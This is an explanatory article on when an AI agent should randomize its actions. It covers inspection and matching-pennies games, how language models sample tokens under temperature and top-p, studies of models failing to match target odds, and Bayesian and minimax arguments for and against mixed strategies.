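# When an aligned AI agent should deliberately randomize its actions

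## What it means for an agent to randomize

An agent randomizes when it sets the probability of each action and then lets chance select one. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program, including an AI system built on a language model (a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece). Most decisions give an agent no reason to randomize, because if one action is better than the rest, an agent that wants the best result takes it every time. In some problems, though, the agent needs to choose the right probabilities.

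Suppose an inspector is responsible for two sites but can visit only one each week. An undetected violation does 3 units of damage at site A and 1 unit at site B. The violator wants to do as much damage as possible and has learned the inspector's habits by watching. If the inspector always visits A, the violator goes to B and does 1 unit of damage a week. If the inspector always visits B, the violator goes to A and does 3. Choosing by a fair coin toss is worse than always visiting A, because the violator then goes to A and escapes notice half the time, doing an average of 1.5 units of damage a week.

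The inspector does best by visiting A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A violation at A then succeeds one time in four and does 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 units of damage on average. A violation at B succeeds three times in four and also does 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 units on average. Visiting A more often would raise the average damage from a violation at B, and visiting it less often would raise the average damage from one at A, so any other probabilities, including always visiting the same site, would allow more damage.

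Game theorists have studied problems like this for decades. In the simplest version, the inspector only decides whether to inspect at all. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that no pair of fixed choices is stable in this version, because one side would always rather switch. The inspector doesn't need to keep the odds secret. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to the right odds gets the other side to act legally for as long as inspections remain. The two-site inspector could also publish the 3/4 probability, as long as this week's draw stays hidden.

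### Policies and targets

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it can recognize. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same situation. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the agent draws one action according to those probabilities. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* uses "stochastic policy" in this sense and gives the soccer penalty kick as an example of a contest in which an opponent can exploit any deterministic policy.

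The phrase "in the same situation" excludes variation that depends only on the situation. An inspector who visits site A in even weeks and site B in odd weeks has a deterministic policy, which anyone with a calendar can work out. If the inspector instead rolls a four-sided die and reads the site off a card, where 1, 2 or 3 means A and 4 means B, the card fixes the site for each roll, so all the randomness comes from the die. An AI system can be good at following the card but bad at producing the random roll, and much of the evidence on language models concerns that difference.

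A target distribution is the set of probabilities with which an agent's actions or answers should occur. For the inspector, it is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De et al., 2026) describes an AI version in which a security agent checks one of four equally valuable servers. The attacker strikes the server the agent is least likely to check, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 minus the smallest checking probability. This is lowest, at 75 percent, when the agent checks each server with probability 0.25.

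Sometimes the instructions state the odds an agent should use, and sometimes the agent has to work them out from the stakes. Working out the odds and acting on them are separate abilities, and an agent can have one without the other. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) therefore tests them separately, with a game in which the model must find the right odds and a second task in which it is given the odds and only has to choose.

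### How a language model draws its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) splits what follows into two operations, reshaping the probabilities and then drawing a token. The draw is like dividing a line of length one into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token's probability, and picking a random point on the line. The token whose piece contains that point is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token.

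Temperature is part of the reshaping step. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to one. Suppose the inspector is a language model that answers with a single token, A or B, and gives them probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

- At T = 1 nothing changes.
- At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.5625 and 0.0625, and dividing by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1.
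- At T = 2 the power is 1/2. The square roots are 0.866 and 0.5, which come to 0.634 and 0.366.

Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and high ones spread it more evenly. By convention, T = 0 means always taking the most likely token. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability.

Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set temperature to 1 by default, and that several leading models now reject any other value. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, reports using 0.6, which would turn a correct 75/25 split into roughly 86/14. It also uses a cut-off called top-p, set at 0.95, which keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities reach 95 percent and discards the rest. This is sensible for prose because it removes very unlikely words, but it also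 means that a coin that should come up heads one time in 200 never does, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

### Measuring spread and distance

Three quantities describe how spread out a probability distribution is and how far it is from a target. Here, q is the target distribution and p is the actual distribution of the agent's actions.

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the options. It is defined as H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over all of them, and its unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. Entropy is zero when one option is certain. With two options, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both are equally likely.

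The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, ½ Σ |p − q|. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are the same, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of outcomes.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p), compares two probability distributions, q and p, by the ratios of their probabilities instead of the differences. It is zero only when q and p are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value.

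At temperature 0.5, the inspector's distribution is p = (0.9, 0.1) and the target is q = (0.75, 0.25). The entropy of p is 0.47 bits and that of q is 0.81 bits, so the visits are too concentrated. The total variation distance is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. The KL divergence D(q‖p) is 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.9) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.1) = −0.20 + 0.33 = 0.13 bits, while D(p‖q) is 0.10 bits. The same measures for the other temperatures, along with the damage a well-informed violator can do, are as follows.

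| Temperature | Odds of A and B | Entropy (bits) | Total variation from target | KL divergence D(q‖p) (bits) | Expected damage per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0 | 0.25 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 / 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.10 |

KL divergence is infinite in the top row because the target includes visits to B and the agent never makes any. By both distances, temperature 2 (bottom row) is closer to the target than temperature 0.5, yet it harms the public more than either temperature 0.5 or never randomizing. The distances measure how far the agent's probabilities are from the target, but the harm from an error depends on the stakes, and here visiting A too rarely is the more harmful error.

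### Noise, confidence and deliberate randomization

The number 0.75 could describe three different facts about an AI inspector. It could be the probability of the token A when the model's output is sampled, the model's reported confidence that the next violation will happen at site A, or the share of weeks in which the model ought to visit site A. People often confuse these, which does harm when someone cites a model's varied output as proof that it can randomize.

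Language models sample tokens at random to keep text from becoming flat and repetitive. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls this intentional randomness, because engineers choose to sample, and distinguishes it from implementation randomness, the variation that comes from the systems running the model and persists even at temperature 0. Both are incidental to a decision such as which site to visit, because neither was designed to produce particular odds over actions.

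Confidence is about the world. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the occasions on which they announce 75 percent, the event happens 75 percent of the time. Aboulalaâ warns against reading a token's probability this way: it estimates how often that token comes next in text of this kind, and a false statement can be a very plausible continuation. Even real confidence is something to report and is no instruction to randomize. A doctor who is 75 percent sure of a diagnosis tells the patient so; she does not give every fourth patient the other diagnosis. (Decision theory mostly takes her side.)

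An agent that randomizes deliberately starts with target probabilities and tries to match them. Sampling tokens is not enough to do this. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) uses separate symbols for the probabilities a task calls for, the probabilities a model gives its tokens, and the frequencies that result. A working sampler makes the frequencies follow the token probabilities, but it does not make the token probabilities match those the task calls for.

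The probabilities a model samples from can be far from the ones it was asked to use. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model to flip a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 0.678. The random draw was fair, but the probabilities were wrong. No temperature setting could have made heads less likely than tails, because temperature preserves the ranking of options. Even when the ranking is right, the temperature needed to correct the probabilities can be unavailable. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found score gaps as wide as 14 natural-log units, which make one option over a million times likelier than the other. Restoring a 70/30 split from that gap takes a temperature near 17, and the interface they used allows a maximum of 2.

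Sampling a token is also different from sampling an action. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so sampling that token doesn't choose between them. The probability of an action is the total probability of every text that expresses it. Reasoning before answering complicates this further, because the model may settle on a site long before it writes the letter. Hundreds of small random choices about phrasing and emphasis influence which site it picks, but no one set the resulting probabilities of A and B.

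### One run, many runs, many copies

Suppose the AI inspector plans eight weeks in a single conversation and writes A, A, A, B, A, A, A, B. Exactly 75 percent of the visits go to A, but a violator who spots the pattern can go to the uninspected site every week. The violator then does 1 unit of damage in three weeks out of four and 3 units in the other, an average of 1.5 per week, which is double the damage under real random draws at the same odds. So the order of visits within one run matters as well as the count. Language models tend to match the requested proportions too closely when they can see their own past choices. When Foster asked for even odds, all 48 of one model's ten-choice sequences held exactly five of each option, whereas with independent draws only about a quarter of sequences would.

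Repeated runs are different because each one starts fresh. The model can't see its earlier choices and balance against them, so if the prompt is identical every time, the right frequencies can appear only if each run draws at the right odds. Researchers check this by asking the identical question many times, as Jang and colleagues did with 50 calls for each pairing of a survey question and a simulated respondent. If the prompts vary, a policy with no randomness can produce the same frequencies. For example, if a model always picks whichever site comes first in the prompt, and half the prompts list A first, the pooled record is exactly 50/50. In one version of Foster's game, all six models came very close to doing this.

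A popular model runs as many copies that answer thousands of people at once, and those copies can randomize independently or together. If 1,000 copies each answer one person and draw independently at 75/25, about 750 people get the first answer, give or take about 14. If the copies all use one shared random number, each copy still has the correct odds, but all 1,000 people get the same answer. A violator who faces a single copy would not notice the difference, but it matters a great deal if the point was to give people different answers.

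Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) suggests that its Claude models imagine the same message arriving from 1,000 different users, and concludes that a model's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices." The model looks for the single reply that is best given everyone who might plausibly be asking, which does not itself require randomizing. For some requests, the best reply is a refusal even if only one sender in a million would do harm.

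An aligned agent, as the term is used here, acts well for the people it serves. Anthropic similarly describes helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions." On this view, randomizing has no value in itself, and the right policy, deterministic or stochastic, is the one that serves those people best. Someone who asks for the safe dose of a medicine wants every copy of the agent to give the right number on every run. The people who live near the two sites want less damage, and the inspector reduces it by rolling a die to choose which site to visit. A single action is poor evidence of whether a policy is the best one, because even the best available policy will sometimes send the inspector to B in a week when the violation happened at A.

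## The case for always taking the best action

The inspector of the two sites rolls a die because the violator has studied the inspector's habits. Suppose instead that violations are split evenly between sites A and B, whatever the inspector does. If the inspector always visits A, the violations at B do 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 units of damage a week. Always visiting B allows 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 units. Rolling the die and visiting A with probability 3/4 allows 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.75 units, which is 50% more than always visiting A.

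A Bayesian agent expresses its uncertainty as probabilities, updates them as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It may toss a coin when two actions tie for best, but it never has to. When one action is better than the others, choosing by coin toss lowers the agent's expected utility.

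### Why no mixture beats its best component

Let U(a, s) be the value of taking action a when the world is in state s, and let p(s) be the probability the agent gives to that state. The expected utility of an action is EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) U(a, s). Now take a policy that chooses each action a with probability δ(a). Its expected utility is

EU(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) Σₛ p(s) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) EU(a).

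The middle step only changes the order of summation. The result is linear in the action probabilities because it is a weighted average of the actions' expected utilities, with weights δ(a) that sum to one. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, wrote in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) that "a weighted mean cannot be greater than all its terms." The policy can equal the best action only if every action it might take is tied for best. Otherwise, its expected utility falls short by the sum, over the inferior actions, of each action's probability times the gap between its expected utility and that of the best action.

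The philosopher Thomas Icard notes in *Why Be Random?* (2019) that the argument doesn't require value to be linear. It only requires convexity, meaning that the value of a mixture of two policies is never higher than the same mixture of their values. Randomizing can therefore be strictly better only if the measure of value is not convex.

The argument also covers long sequences of choices. In a Markov decision process, an agent sees the current state, acts, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. Suppose the agent observes the state fully, the rules never change, and there are finitely many states and actions. At the last step the agent faces an ordinary choice, so some single action is best in each state. That fixes V(s′), the value of arriving in state s′ with one step left. One step earlier, action a in state s is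 worth

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

the immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. This is again one fixed number per action, so some single action is best there too. Repeating the step back to the beginning produces a deterministic policy that no stochastic policy can beat. The same is true of processes that never end, as long as the agent discounts later rewards by a constant factor.

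### What it costs to guess in proportion

Suppose an agent answers quiz questions that each have two possible answers, and it correctly believes the first has a 0.7 chance of being right and the second 0.3. If it says the first answer with probability g, it is right with probability 0.7g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.3 + 0.4g. This increases with g, so the agent should always say the first answer, which makes it right 70 percent of the time. If it instead chooses each answer with probability equal to its confidence, so that g = 0.7, it is right 58 percent of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

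Sampling in proportion gives answers with the same overall mix as the truth, but it gets fewer questions right because the agent doesn't know when the second answer is correct. Over 100 questions, it gives the second answer about 30 times and is right on only 9 of them, while the first answer would have been right on 21. Those 12 lost answers account for the whole drop from 70 correct to 58.

Suppose a language model answers a question with one of two tokens, gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, and is well calibrated. At temperature 1, it makes the mistake of choosing each answer in proportion to its probability, and is right 58 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, it chooses the likelier answer about 84 percent of the time and is right 64 percent of the time. At temperature 0, it always chooses the likelier answer and is right 70 percent of the time.

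### Opponents, experiments and exploration

People do randomize on purpose in games, in medical trials and in machine learning, and Bayesians have an answer in each case.

For games, the best-known answer comes from Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. As *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) summarizes their position, a player should form probabilities for the other players' moves and then maximize expected utility, and Bayesian rationality does not dictate what those probabilities should be. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), treats other people's acts like "chance events, natural disasters and acts of God." On this approach, the inspector estimates the probability x that the next violation will be at A. Visiting A allows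 an expected 1 − x units of damage and visiting B allows 3x, so the inspector should go to A if x is above 1/4 and to B if it is below, without rolling a die. Kadane and Larkey also thought that the distinction between games of pure conflict and other games mattered less than game theorists supposed, and that the distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly mattered more. The second point makes sense for a Bayesian, since a player who meets the same opponent again can learn from the earlier games.

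The game theorist John Harsanyi objected in the same journal issue. In his *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, he wrote that rejecting game theory's solutions meant "throwing away an important piece of information," namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. For example, if the inspector concludes that A is the likely target and so always goes to A, a clever violator has a reason to go to B, and the estimate x is no longer reasonable.

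Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, agreed that Kadane and Larkey had ignored how a rational player must consider what the others think about him. But he still found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin." His theoretical reason was that a player in equilibrium randomizes only to keep the others from changing their strategies, and gains nothing directly from it. He proposed interpreting the probabilities as the other players' uncertainty about what the player will do. Suppose two people each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. Each knows which side they are about to show, and the probability of one half describes their opponent's uncertainty about it.

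On Aumann's reading, only the violator needs to be unsure when inspections will happen. The inspector can therefore follow a fixed, secret timetable until the violator has watched long enough to work it out.

A different worry in medical trials is that an unnoticed difference between the two groups of patients will distort the result. Icard illustrates the Bayesian answer with an experimenter who must give a treatment to two of four participants, two of whom have the one trait that could affect the outcome. Four of the six possible choices put one person with the trait in each group, and the experimenter should use one of those four. Choosing at random among all six would, one time in three, put both people with the trait in the same group, and the experimenter would learn much less about the treatment. The example assumes that the experimenter knows which trait matters, whereas the usual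 defense of randomized trials is that nobody can list every trait that might.

Machine learning programs often make some choices at random so that they keep trying unfamiliar actions. Icard compares this to a diner deciding between a dish known to be good and one that might be better. Bayesians reply that trying something new is itself an action with an expected value, because what the diner learns improves later meals. A diner who could work out every possible sequence of meals would know exactly when to experiment, without tossing a coin. Bayesians admit that this calculation is usually far beyond any real agent. Icard quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that for every randomized method there is a better nonrandomized one that uses the same data but "requires more thinking," and Savage, who attributed the need for randomizing to "the imperfection of actual people." Both remarks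 allow for a good deal of randomizing, since every agent built so far is imperfect and has limited time to think.

### Testing and accountability

Deterministic policies are also easier to test and debug, which may matter more to developers than the proof. If an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, one test shows what it does there. If it instead takes a harmful action 1 percent of the time, a tester who runs the situation 100 times has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no harmful action. It takes about 300 clean runs of each situation to be 95 percent confident that the true rate there is below 1 percent. When something goes wrong, engineers can replay a deterministic agent and reproduce the failure.

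Randomizing also makes accountability harder. If an agent denies someone a loan, that person can reasonably ask why, and "the draw went against you" is a poor answer when someone with an identical application got the money. Icard observes that an agent who acts on a coin flip gives up some authorship of the action and perhaps some responsibility for it. He cites experiments by Keren and Teigen (2010) in which people were reluctant to leave serious moral choices to chance even when they judged the options to be equally good.

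A deterministic policy can still be unpredictable. It can answer the same question differently when a comma is moved, and no tester can try every wording. A stochastic policy with published odds may be easier to forecast over a thousand cases than a deterministic policy that nobody understands, and developers can log the random draws so that others can check them. The practical case is a good reason to make deterministic behavior the default, but it must be weighed against the benefits of randomizing.

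### Ties

When two actions tie for best, every mixture of them has the same expected utility, so randomizing is permitted but never required. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, adds that a coin doesn't break the tie, because an agent that can choose among coins of any bias now has infinitely many equally good options, one for each coin. Taking whichever option comes first alphabetically works just as well. Philosophers disagree about how often exact ties occur; Montaigne thought there was always some difference, however slight.

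Ties matter more than this suggests, because they occur in games. If the inspector thinks that exactly one violation in four will be at A, visiting A and visiting B both allow 0.75 units of damage. The inspector then expects the same damage at any odds, including the 75/25 odds that protect the public from a violator who is watching. Zollman argues that, in general, a player who knows the others are playing their part of such an equilibrium has no positive reason to play their own.

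### When the agent has no usable probabilities

The proof assumes the agent can supply p(s), but sometimes it can't. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. The agent names a color, draws a ball at random, and wins if the colors match. An agent that always says red wins with probability r, the share of red balls, which could be zero. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose the color wins with probability ½r + ½(1 − r) = ½, whatever the value of r.

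Daniel Ellsberg made urns like this famous in 1961 by pointing out that many people would rather bet on an urn they know to be half red and half black. The decision analyst Howard Raiffa replied that they had no reason to, because anyone can choose a color by flipping a coin and have an even chance of winning, whatever the mix in the urn. Raiffa was defending Savage's theory, but his argument also shows that randomizing guarantees the agent even odds, which choosing either color outright does not.

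An agent that expects half the balls to be red already thinks it will win half the time with either color, so by its own estimate the coin adds nothing. If it expects 60 percent to be red, flipping the coin instead of betting on red lowers its estimated chance of winning from 60 to 50 percent. The guarantee helps an agent that judges options by their worst case, or one that has no estimate it is willing to act on.

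Savage gave a richer example with three numbered coins, either two pennies and a dime or one penny and two dimes. The agent has to say whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime, and it loses 8 if it guesses wrong. It may look at one coin first, but then it loses 1 whatever it guesses. If it guesses by tossing a fair coin without looking, its expected loss is 4. If it always looks at coin 1 and guesses that the odd one is the other kind, it loses 9 when coin 1 is the odd one and 1 otherwise. If it instead picks the coin to look at randomly, with probability 1/3 each, it looks at the odd one a third of the time, and its expected loss is 1 + 8/3 = 3⅔ however the coins are arranged. Savage proved that no policy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

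However, an agent that considers all six arrangements equally likely also expects to lose 3⅔ if it always looks at coin 1. Randomizing helps the agent only if those probabilities are wrong, for instance because someone deliberately made coin 1 the odd one.

Savage had doubts about what he called the minimax rule, which is to pick the option with the smallest guaranteed loss. His counterexample was an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. An agent following the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although betting against obsolescence was clearly an excellent investment. But when the guaranteed loss was small, Savage could imagine choosing the minimax option over one that his own probabilities favored, because "I do not feel I know my own mind well enough" to rely on them. Icard similarly argues that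 an agent that has run out of time to think should take whatever option looks best at that point, which is sometimes a coin toss.

### Regret after the draw

Zollman's paper is the most thorough attack on these justifications. His main example is a traveler choosing between a flight with a short layover and one with a long layover. The short layover is worth 1 if the first leg is on time and 0 if it is late. The traveler knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20 and 70 percent, and compares options by their lowest expected utility across that range. Zollman doesn't specify the value of the long layover, so suppose it is worth 0.8 if the first leg is late and only 0.2 if it is on time, because the traveler hates having wasted time in an airport.

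| Choice | Expected utility, 20% chance of delay | Expected utility, 70% chance of delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short layover | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long layover | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Fair coin | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

By this rule, tossing a coin is strictly better than choosing either flight. The traveler asks a friend to toss it and book accordingly, and the friend reports heads, for the short layover. The traveler's worst case drops from 0.46 to 0.30, and the long layover would have been better. The traveler would prefer not to have heard the result, or to toss again. Zollman argues that this happens whenever someone strictly prefers a mixture to one of the actions in it, because they are worse off by their own standards if the draw selects that action. A Bayesian never has this problem, because a Bayesian randomizes only between equally good actions.

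Zollman finds the same problem in several other cases. A father who can attend only his daughter's softball game or his son's concert tosses a coin to be fair. Once it lands, the losing child can ask him to toss again. Tossing a coin gives a person torn between career and family an expected value of 0.5 however they weigh the two, but after the toss they have still given up one for the other.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk drops linearity by letting agents give extra or reduced weight to the chance of doing well. Zollman describes a risk-loving agent with two gambles. The first pays −10 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise, and the second pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise. The agent replaces the probability of getting at least a given payoff with its square root. It therefore values the first gamble at 1.38 and the second at 1.80, but assigns 2.42 to a mixture that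 takes the first with probability 0.517 and the second otherwise. If the draw then selects the first gamble, the agent wishes it had chosen the second.

He argues that other reasons for tossing a coin are really reasons to pursue aims that could be met without randomizing. A scientist may assign patients at random to convince a suspicious colleague, but the same motive would support making a better assignment and passing it off as random, if the scientist could. A poker player wants the opponent to be uncertain, and a deterministic habit that the opponent couldn't detect would work just as well. He thinks the strongest case for randomizing is that of an agent that can't remember what it has already done.

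The objection from regret is less serious for an AI system than for a traveler because it depends on someone being able to reconsider after the draw. A developer can choose a policy in advance and have the software draw and act in a single step, so the only decision to judge is the policy as a whole. The objection still applies if the agent sees the draw and then reasons about what to do, because it may find an argument for overruling an unfavorable result.

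### What the proof assumes

The mathematics isn't in dispute, so anyone who thinks an agent should randomize for reasons other than breaking a tie has to reject one of its assumptions. Besides the use of expected utility itself, four assumptions matter most.

- The world does not react to the policy. The proof uses the same p(s) for every choice of δ. A violator who learns the inspector's odds changes p(s) in response, and the expected damage is then no longer linear in those odds. People who favor randomizing against opponents disagree with the Bayesian here.
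- The agent can use all it has learned. It has to turn its evidence into probabilities, find the best action and tell apart situations that call for different ones. Icard shows that a limited memory alone can make randomizing strictly better, even if the agent reasons perfectly in every other way.
- The agent's objective can be trusted. The best action by U is the best action for people only if U measures what they care about. If U contains errors, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will tend to pick actions whose scores are too high, which gives some people a reason to spread its choices over several good ones.
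- Only the outcome of each single choice matters. The proof values a policy by averaging over separate outcomes. If a thousand copies of an agent all send drivers down the same road, the harm comes from how many made the same choice. And if the aim is for answers to reflect the range of views in a population, the target is the distribution itself, which no single answer can match.

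## Randomizing against opponents who can predict or learn

The Bayesian proof assumes the world stays fixed while the agent chooses, but a violator who studies the inspector reacts to the inspector's policy. If the inspector visits site A with probability a, a violation at B does a units of damage on average and a violation at A does 3(1 − a). A violator who knows this probability chooses the site where the expected damage is larger, so the expected damage is max(a, 3(1 − a)) units a week, which is lowest at a = 3/4. A mixture can be better than both fixed choices because the expected damage is no longer a weighted average of the damage under each.

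Game theory studies what happens when each side reasons this way about the other.

### Solving a game of matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players choose at the same time. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The economists Goeree and Holt ran an uneven version with human subjects in 2001, and Foster later gave it to language models. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Row wants a match, which is Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and Column wants to avoid one. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff, the second is Column's, and k is a prize the experimenter can vary.

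| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

When k is above 1, one player in every cell would do better by switching actions, so any equilibrium must be in mixed strategies. A player is willing to mix two actions only if both earn the same on average, so each player's probabilities must make the *other* player indifferent.

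Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from Left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from Right. Both payoffs equal 1.5 when p = 1/2.

Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row earns kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k, and Row then earns 2 − 1/k either way. At k = 8, Column plays Left one time in eight and Row earns 1.875.

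Raising Row's prize from 2 to 8 leaves Row's equilibrium probability of playing Top at 1/2 and cuts Column's probability of playing Left from 1/2 to 1/8. This surprises most people, because a bigger prize for Top looks like a reason to play Top more. But if Row did so, Column would respond by playing Right, and Row would rarely collect the prize. With the prize at 8, 96 percent of Goeree and Holt's subjects in Row's position chose Top, and the language models that Foster allowed to reason first did much the same.

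### What a predictable player loses

Suppose Row plays Top 96 percent of the time and Column finds out. Column now earns 1.04 from Left and 1.96 from Right, so Column always plays Right. This raises Column's payoff from 1.5 to 1.96, and the gain of 0.46 is the exploitability of Row's strategy. Row favored Top for its high payoff against Left, which Column now never plays. Row therefore earns 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 1.04 instead of 1.875, a loss of nearly 45 percent.

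Here are the results at k = 8 for several values of Row's odds, when Column knows them and replies as well as possible.

| Probability of Top | Column's best reply | Column earns | Exploitability | Row earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | Left | 1.875 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| 0.49 | Left | 1.51 | 0.01 | 4.43 |
| 0.50 | Either | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 to 4.50 |
| 0.51 | Right | 1.51 | 0.01 | 1.49 |
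| 0.96 | Right | 1.96 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| 1 | Right | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An opponent needs very little data to exploit a strong habit. If Row plays Top 96 percent of the time, a single observation has a 96 percent chance of revealing Row's preferred choice. If Row plays Top only 55 percent of the time, Column needs about 270 observations to have a 95 percent chance that the choice seen most often is the one Row favors, and knowing Row's preference is then worth only 0.05 a game. Small errors in the odds are therefore slow to detect and give an opponent little to gain. But Foster points out that experience against one AI agent could help an opponent beat others that run the same model. Opponents of a popular model may therefore have far more observations to learn from than they would against any human player.

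### A guaranteed floor

Column's equilibrium odds at k = 8 limit Row to 1.875 on average, because Top and Bottom both earn that much against them. Row can also guarantee an average of 1.875 by playing Top with probability 1/8, which earns 8 × 1/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 1.875 against Left and 1 × 1/8 + 2 × 7/8 = 1.875 against Right. The most that Row can guarantee therefore equals the least that Column can limit Row to.

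John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is true of every two-player game with finitely many actions, as long as both players can randomize. If x and y are the two players' mixed strategies and u(x, y) is Row's average payoff, his minimax theorem states that

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

Without randomizing, the payoff Row can guarantee can be lower than the limit Column can put on it. Here, Row can guarantee only 1 with a fixed choice, because Top and Bottom each earn 1 against one of Column's choices. Column's best fixed choice is Right, which limits Row to 2. If both players can randomize, Row can guarantee 1.875 on average, and Column can limit Row to that same average.

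In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so limiting your opponent's gain also limits your own loss. The inspector of the two sites is playing such a game and can hold the average damage to 0.75 units, but no lower, because the violator can guarantee that much on average.

Matching pennies at k = 8 is not zero-sum, so the odds that best limit Column's payoff differ from those that best protect Row's. If Row plays Top half the time, Column can earn no more than 1.5, but Row is also guaranteed only 1.5, which it gets if Column always plays Right. Playing Top one time in eight guarantees Row 1.875 but lets Column earn 1.875 by always playing Left. The extra 0.375 available to Column is the strategy's exploitability, and it doesn't reduce Row's payoff. A developer who wants to protect an agent's own payoff should therefore compute the safest odds from that payoff, because a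 low exploitability score doesn't ensure a high minimum payoff.

A player who plays safe against a weak opponent misses possible gains. If Column carelessly plays Left half the time, Row earns 4.5 a game by always playing Top, 3 by playing Top half the time, and 1.875 by playing the safest odds, the same as against an expert. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each action with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against everyone, including someone who always plays rock. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, observes that championship players clearly don't choose uniformly, because they couldn't expect to outscore anyone that way.

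An agent that exploits a weak opponent's mistakes becomes predictable. In a simple learning method called fictitious play, for example, an agent counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best reply to those frequencies. An opponent who knows this can do the same count, work out the agent's next move and beat it almost every time, as *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* explains. An opponent can also play badly on purpose to teach a learning agent a poor habit, then change tactics. Luce and Raiffa, whose 1957 textbook Icard quotes, valued mixed strategies because they don't "permit us to fall prey to our human frailty." The equilibrium mix suits an agent that might be facing a cleverer opponent, but an agent can reasonably depart from it when it has good evidence that the other player has a fixed weakness.

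### Why an indifferent player should keep to the odds

In equilibrium, Row earns 1.875 from Top, from Bottom and from every mixture of the two, so it's unclear why Row should play Top exactly half the time. Gibbard finds this strange in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. If the mixed strategy is rational, then by ordinary expected utility reasoning, so is every move it might produce and any other lottery over those moves.

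Learning programs have the same problem. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes two programs that learn to play a soccer penalty kick. At equilibrium, the kicker should kick right with probability 0.4 and the goalkeeper should jump right with probability 0.3. In one run, the programs ended at 0.399 and 0.338. Such programs tend to find the equilibrium and then drift away, because a player's average payoff doesn't change when it drifts, as long as the other player keeps to its equilibrium probabilities. The other player can then exploit the drift, which may be why their strategies often cycle.

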